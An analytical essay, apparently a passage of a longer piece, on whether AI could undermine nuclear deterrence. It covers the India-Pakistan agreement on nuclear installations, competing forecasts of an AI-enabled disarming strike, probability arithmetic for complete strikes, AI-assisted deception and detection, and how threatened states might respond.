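Under an agreement signed on 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan may not attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. It covers reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and other places that hold nuclear material. Each January the two governments exchange lists of these sites with their coordinates, and when the 2025 crisis began they had done so every year since 1992. McClafferty notes that in April 2025 Pakistan said it would hold bilateral agreements with India "in abeyance". There is no good evidence, however, that either side attacked a reactor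 or an enrichment plant.

The agreement does not mention air bases or missile garrisons. Its wording might cover a warhead store, but a state that hides its warheads is unlikely to give their coordinates to its enemy. The lists are secret. If the Indian air marshal meant his remark about Kirana Hills literally, Pakistan had probably not listed anything there.

A similar pledge for nuclear forces would have the same problem, because a list of protected launchers would also be a list of targets. Silos, large radars and air bases are easier to include, since rivals already know where they are, but air bases are also used in conventional wars. One of the Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya had a Kh-101 cruise missile under its wing when a drone reached it, and Ukraine could hardly promise to spare aircraft that were bombing its cities. New START is a partial model because it generally barred each side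 from basing nuclear and non-nuclear heavy bombers together. A pledge could protect only bases whose aircraft stay out of conventional wars, but Pakistan may have too few aircraft to reserve any for nuclear missions.

A narrower promise to spare warhead stores, early-warning radars and nuclear command centres seems more realistic. Attacking these sites would greatly increase a state's fear of losing its ability to retaliate, but would usually do little to win a conventional war. The promise would also need to include a safe distance around each site, because an attacker aiming at Nur Khan's runway could hit the planning offices by mistake. Satellites could help check compliance, since craters are much easier to see than hidden warheads.

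Such a promise would leave *f* unchanged, so a state would still have to trust a rival that knew where its weapons were. Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three large nuclear powers, but sees more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons. A pledge among those three would not have bound Ukraine. It would also be hard to enforce against an attacker who denied responsibility. A ballistic missile's path shows roughly where it came from, but the path of a drone launched from a lorry outside the fence does not help identify who sent it.

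## Whether advanced AI could find every weapon at once

An attacker that finds most of a rival's nuclear weapons still faces retaliation from the rest. Some writers expect much more capable AI to solve that problem. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". In his account, superintelligent AI would find the weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that it would be so easy. Nuclear weapons can run on 1950s technology, nobody can hack them directly because they are not networked, and better AI does not make seawater carry the sound of submarines more clearly.

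### The case that a disarming strike could become possible

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more specific forecast that does not depend on superintelligence. It argues that the cost of finding and intercepting nuclear forces has protected them more than physics has, and forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by doing most of the design, programming and paperwork. A state with a large AI lead could then afford huge numbers of radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices.

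The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. The defence would have the advantage if the interceptor cost $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two prices equal, and a defence usually needs more than one interceptor per missile.

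A tenfold fall in costs is itself ambitious. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, the other 31 to 51 per cent would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Some parts could get much cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale accepts that mass production is the biggest uncertainty, because factories rely on unwritten know-how.

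In a longer analysis, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. Mobile launchers would be in their garrisons, so only the submarines at sea would be hard to find. Missiles fired on low trajectories from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in about ten minutes, before leaders had decided what to do. Missile defences would stop any surviving missiles launched in retaliation.

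Pimpale also thinks more accurate missiles would make such an attack easier for leaders to contemplate. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from an attack on American silos would kill between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people. A warhead that landed within 10 to 15 metres of a silo could destroy it with a 0.3-kiloton explosion, and Pimpale thinks an attack using such warheads might kill tens of thousands of people in total.

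The number of targets is still a problem for an attacker. Pimpale cites a 2006 calculation by Lieber and Press in which a strike on Russia needed 2,890 warheads for 799 aim points. The United States now has about 1,800 warheads deployed, though better accuracy would reduce the number needed.

### The case that deterrence will probably hold

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, assessed the same forces on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. On submarines, they largely follow Stefanick, who expects the side hiding them to keep its advantage.

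AI could reduce by orders of magnitude the area an attacker has to search for mobile launchers. But crews could respond by using decoys, hanging nets over roads and driving faster, none of which requires advanced AI. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites used in the search.

Missile defence has to distinguish warheads from decoys, and a rival can hide or distort the test data an algorithm would need to learn the difference. Winter-Levy mentions American discussion of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale thinks 100,000 interceptors in orbit could cost about $20 billion. The systems differ, but the 175-fold difference in price shows how much Pimpale's forecast relies on cheap production. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear weapon delivered by underwater drone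 or smuggled in beforehand by agents.

Attacking the command system looks more promising, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help. A cyberattack might delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for weapons. However, the American system has more than 150 parts, some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

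### What they disagree about

Pimpale, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all expect AI to improve detection and defenders to respond, but they disagree about who would adapt faster. Pimpale expects the state with better AI to overcome each countermeasure before its rival can develop another. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think cheap countermeasures will usually be enough.

Pimpale's own example of mobile launchers gives some support to each view. A defender could cover remote roads within months with metal mesh, which would block radar. Cameras can see through mesh, so the defender would add cloth. The attacker might then build satellites that detect exhaust gas leaking from the resulting tunnel, and the defender would have to seal the tunnel or run its launchers on electricity. By then, a cheap force that could use any road would have become an expensive one confined to a few known tunnels. But many launchers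 would still survive, which is what an attacker needs to prevent.

How long an AI lead lasts matters as much as how large it is. Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI, and that a disarming capability would take two to five years to build once a state had a sufficient lead. If China matched American AI seven months later, it would have equally good AI for most of that time. His scenario therefore depends on the gap growing. He thinks it might, because better AI can speed up work on the next generation of AI and governments may stop secrets from leaking between laboratories.

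An attacker would also struggle to keep its plans secret while building the missile defence that makes them viable. A rival taken by surprise would still have its launchers in their garrisons, but Pimpale admits that nobody can disguise a large interceptor network. A rival that watched one being built over several years would probably send its launchers out and put more submarines to sea.

### The arithmetic of a complete strike

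Suppose a state has *N* launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker destroys each launcher with probability *p*. If the failures are independent, the chance that none survives is *p* to the power *N*. Now suppose a missile defence stops each surviving missile with probability *q*. The chance that nothing gets through is

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))^*N*

The table gives results for 100 launchers and a defence that stops 90 per cent of missiles, which is far better than any country's current defence.

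| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that nothing gets through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

Without missile defence, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would almost always leave the other side something to retaliate with. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, it would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one. It would also have to destroy the silos and submarines. If it had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the three forces completely, and these chances were independent, it would have about a 73 per cent chance of destroying everything.

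*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker would have to gain for such a gamble to be worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of complete success, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of mounting the attack. If *I* is small enough to ignore, the gain must be more than 160 times the damage when the chance of success is 0.6 per cent, and about two-thirds of the damage when the chance is 61 per cent. The formula compares attacking with peace, whereas Ellsberg's threshold compares it with the risk of being attacked. The formula also treats every failure as equally bad, whether one missile gets through or fifty.

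### When one flaw affects many weapons

In practice, failures would often have a common cause. For example, a new kind of camouflage might hide a whole brigade of launchers, or a stolen patrol schedule might expose the whole brigade. The next table shows three cases that each average five survivors out of 100.

| Cause of failure | Chance that none survives | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher escapes or not independently | 0.6% | About 10 survive |
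| A 10% chance of a hidden flaw that lets 41% escape; otherwise 1% escape | 33% | About 41 survive |
| A 5% chance of a flaw that lets all of them escape; otherwise none do | 95% | All 100 survive |

Shared flaws therefore make complete success much more likely, but they also make failure far worse. An attacker who looked only at the average would think the three cases were equally dangerous. In the last case, a system could work perfectly in every exercise and then miss the entire force in a real attack.

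A defender can protect its weapons by hiding them in different ways. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of defeating any one method of hiding. If all 100 launchers use the same method, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing them all. If half use one method and half use another with unrelated weaknesses, that chance falls to 1 per cent. The chance of losing at least 50 launchers rises from 10 to 19 per cent, but 50 survivors would be plenty for retaliation. Submarines, launchers and silos already provide this variety, which is a strong reason to doubt that a single breakthrough could expose everything.

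AI could weaken that protection by producing several breakthroughs at once. A research system good enough to find submarines might also be good at finding launchers and breaking into command networks, so the three forces would no longer fail independently.

### How many survivors would be enough

Technical analysis cannot settle how many weapons must survive to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that a rival with 10 per cent of its weapons left can still do unbearable damage, so destroying the other 90 per cent achieves little. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

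Missile defence matters most when few weapons survive. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Against five missiles with one warhead each, it could fire at least eight interceptors at each warhead and have a better than 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, if the misses were independent. If each missile carried three warheads, the chance of stopping them all would fall to about 21 per cent. Against 100 warheads from one submarine, the interceptors would stop only about 24.

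These figures overstate the defence's chances because they leave out decoys. If each of the five warheads came with four indistinguishable decoys, the defence would have fewer than two interceptors per object and only about a one-in-five chance of stopping all five warheads.

Only some of the interceptors in an orbital network would be close enough to any one launch, and Pimpale warns that a submarine firing ten or more missiles in quick succession could exhaust those in range. A lone mobile launcher would be much easier to counter because it has only one missile to fire.

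### Hiding with AI

AI can also help the side that is hiding. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding and finding as a competition, and expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps get thicker. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their idea of "fog of war machines", which are AI systems that plan deception. Such a system could coordinate decoys, create false radio traffic and move forces when no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real forces on purpose to add to the confusion.

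The idea predates the 2026 report. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) proposed it during an earlier wave of enthusiasm for military AI, and Edward Geist, who wrote the 2018 RAND study with Lohn, developed it in a 2023 book. Geist also co-wrote the 2026 report, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite his work. Much of the case that AI favours hiding therefore comes from one person's research, so the consensus is less independent than it may appear.

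In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist argues that more data does not help if some of it is false, according to a review by Lin (2025). To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the enemy is cheating, and that theory may be wrong. Extra computing power does not fix this, since even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

The other part comes from the mathematics of computation. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If a satellite photographs 10 similar lorries on three successive passes, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the lorries across the three sets of images. With 20 lorries there are about 6 × 10³⁶. Good software can quickly rule out most of these, for example because a lorry cannot drive 200 kilometres in ten minutes, but a clever opponent can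 arrange its vehicles so that many possibilities remain.

Lin points out that this result applies to the worst case. Ordinary situations may be much easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing than a perfect one. This objection is serious for most battles but less so for a disarming strike, because the defender will try to create the worst case and an approximate answer may miss the few launchers that matter.

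Even deception that rarely works could stop an attacker from destroying every launcher. If decoys led the attacker's software to dismiss one real launcher in 50 as a fake, the chance of destroying all 100 could not exceed about 13 per cent, however good its weapons were. The defender also knows its own forces better than the attacker does, so it can test a trick against them before using it. War on the Rocks adds that software for spotting fake signals has to learn from genuine ones, and that a state can make its genuine signals look slightly fake.

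There is less evidence from real wars. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) reports that the American bombers that struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 used deception to conceal when and where they would attack. This shows that deception still works against a state with weak air defences, but in this case the attacker used it, and the strike doesn't show that AI would make deception more effective.

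Deception also carries risks for stability. False radio traffic meant to hide a launcher could look like preparation for an attack, and fake launchers would make a treaty limit harder to check. A state that hides its weapons successfully may have less reason to launch on warning, but its rival also has grounds to doubt anything it observes.

### Knowing that nothing is missing

Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials said an AI system had found all of China's nuclear weapons. The president would want to know how they could be sure, and there is no good way to check without attacking.

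One way to estimate the total number of launchers would be to compare the results of two independent detection methods, as ecologists do to count fish in a lake. Suppose satellites detect 80 launchers, intercepted signals reveal 80, and 64 are on both lists. Signals have then revealed 80 per cent of the launchers known from satellites, which suggests that they have revealed about the same share of all launchers. The total would be 100, and the two methods together would have found 96.

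The estimate is accurate only if the methods miss different launchers. A state that wanted to keep a reserve would hide launchers from both methods by keeping them silent in a deep tunnel. If it had hidden another ten this way, the estimate would still be 100.

Practice in peacetime would help, but not enough. To be 95 per cent confident of the 99.95 per cent success rate in the earlier example, the attacker would need about 6,000 trials without a failure. It would also need to know when it had failed, but a launcher that the system never detected would not be recorded as a miss. A spy with access to the rival's records could reveal some of these misses, but not how the launchers would behave in a war.

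Cyberweapons are at least as hard to test. Winter-Levy notes that testing one on a real command network might look like the start of an attack, while a simulated network is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one. Even after weeks of bombing in 2026, American and Israeli intelligence disagreed about how many launchers Iran had left.

These doubts would probably stop most leaders most of the time. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. In a crisis, though, leaders would give these doubts less weight.

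### What a threatened state might do first

A rival would respond before it had proof that the system worked. Goldstein and Salib suggest that, besides delegating launch authority, a threatened state might build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. In their most extreme example, a weak state threatens to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defence would be useless against that threat, because the weapons would never leave the ground. All these measures would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

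The state could also try to close the AI gap by sabotaging its rival's training runs or cutting off the rival's supply of chips. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for "mutually-assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters each power from seeking a decisive lead. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only before the leading state had trained AI good enough to keep its advantage. That gives a frightened rival a reason to act quickly, even on poor evidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that some governments might even accept a risk of nuclear war to stop another country from gaining such power.

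Pimpale is pessimistic about a treaty to limit satellites, interceptors or computing, because the leading state would have nothing to gain. This seems too strong. The leader would gain from a treaty that kept its rival from adopting a dead hand or attacking its data centres. Its lead would also be worth little if it provoked a war before the new weapons were ready.

### What AI can speed up and what still takes years

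AI research moved faster in 2026 than Pimpale's forecast assumed. He wrote that systems at the time could do software tasks that take a person about an hour, with 80 per cent accuracy, and expected them to handle tasks that take several days in the early 2030s. By December, the best systems were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

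Building things has not sped up in the same way. If design takes 60 per cent of a ten-year project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 4.6 years, because testing and construction take as long as before. Pimpale's estimates for the mid-2030s already assume a lot of help from AI:

| Step | Time needed | Who it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh and cloth over patrol roads | Weeks to months | Defender |
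| Network to find submarines | 2–4 years | Attacker |
| Missile defence against a weakened retaliation | 3–5 years | Attacker |
| New class of submarine | 5–7 years at best | Mostly the defender |

Today's military projects take years. The first American satellites designed to track moving vehicles continuously are due to launch in 2028. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). The paper warns that a defender working at that pace might not keep up if AI greatly accelerated science.

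A disarming strike on Russia or China before the early 2030s looks very unlikely, however good the software gets, because the satellites and interceptors it would need do not exist. After that, the likelihood depends mostly on whether one country can stay far ahead for several years.

A sudden improvement in how a state analyses data it already collects is the danger that could arrive soonest. Winter-Levy warns that rivals might not notice such a breakthrough, which would leave them no time to prepare countermeasures.
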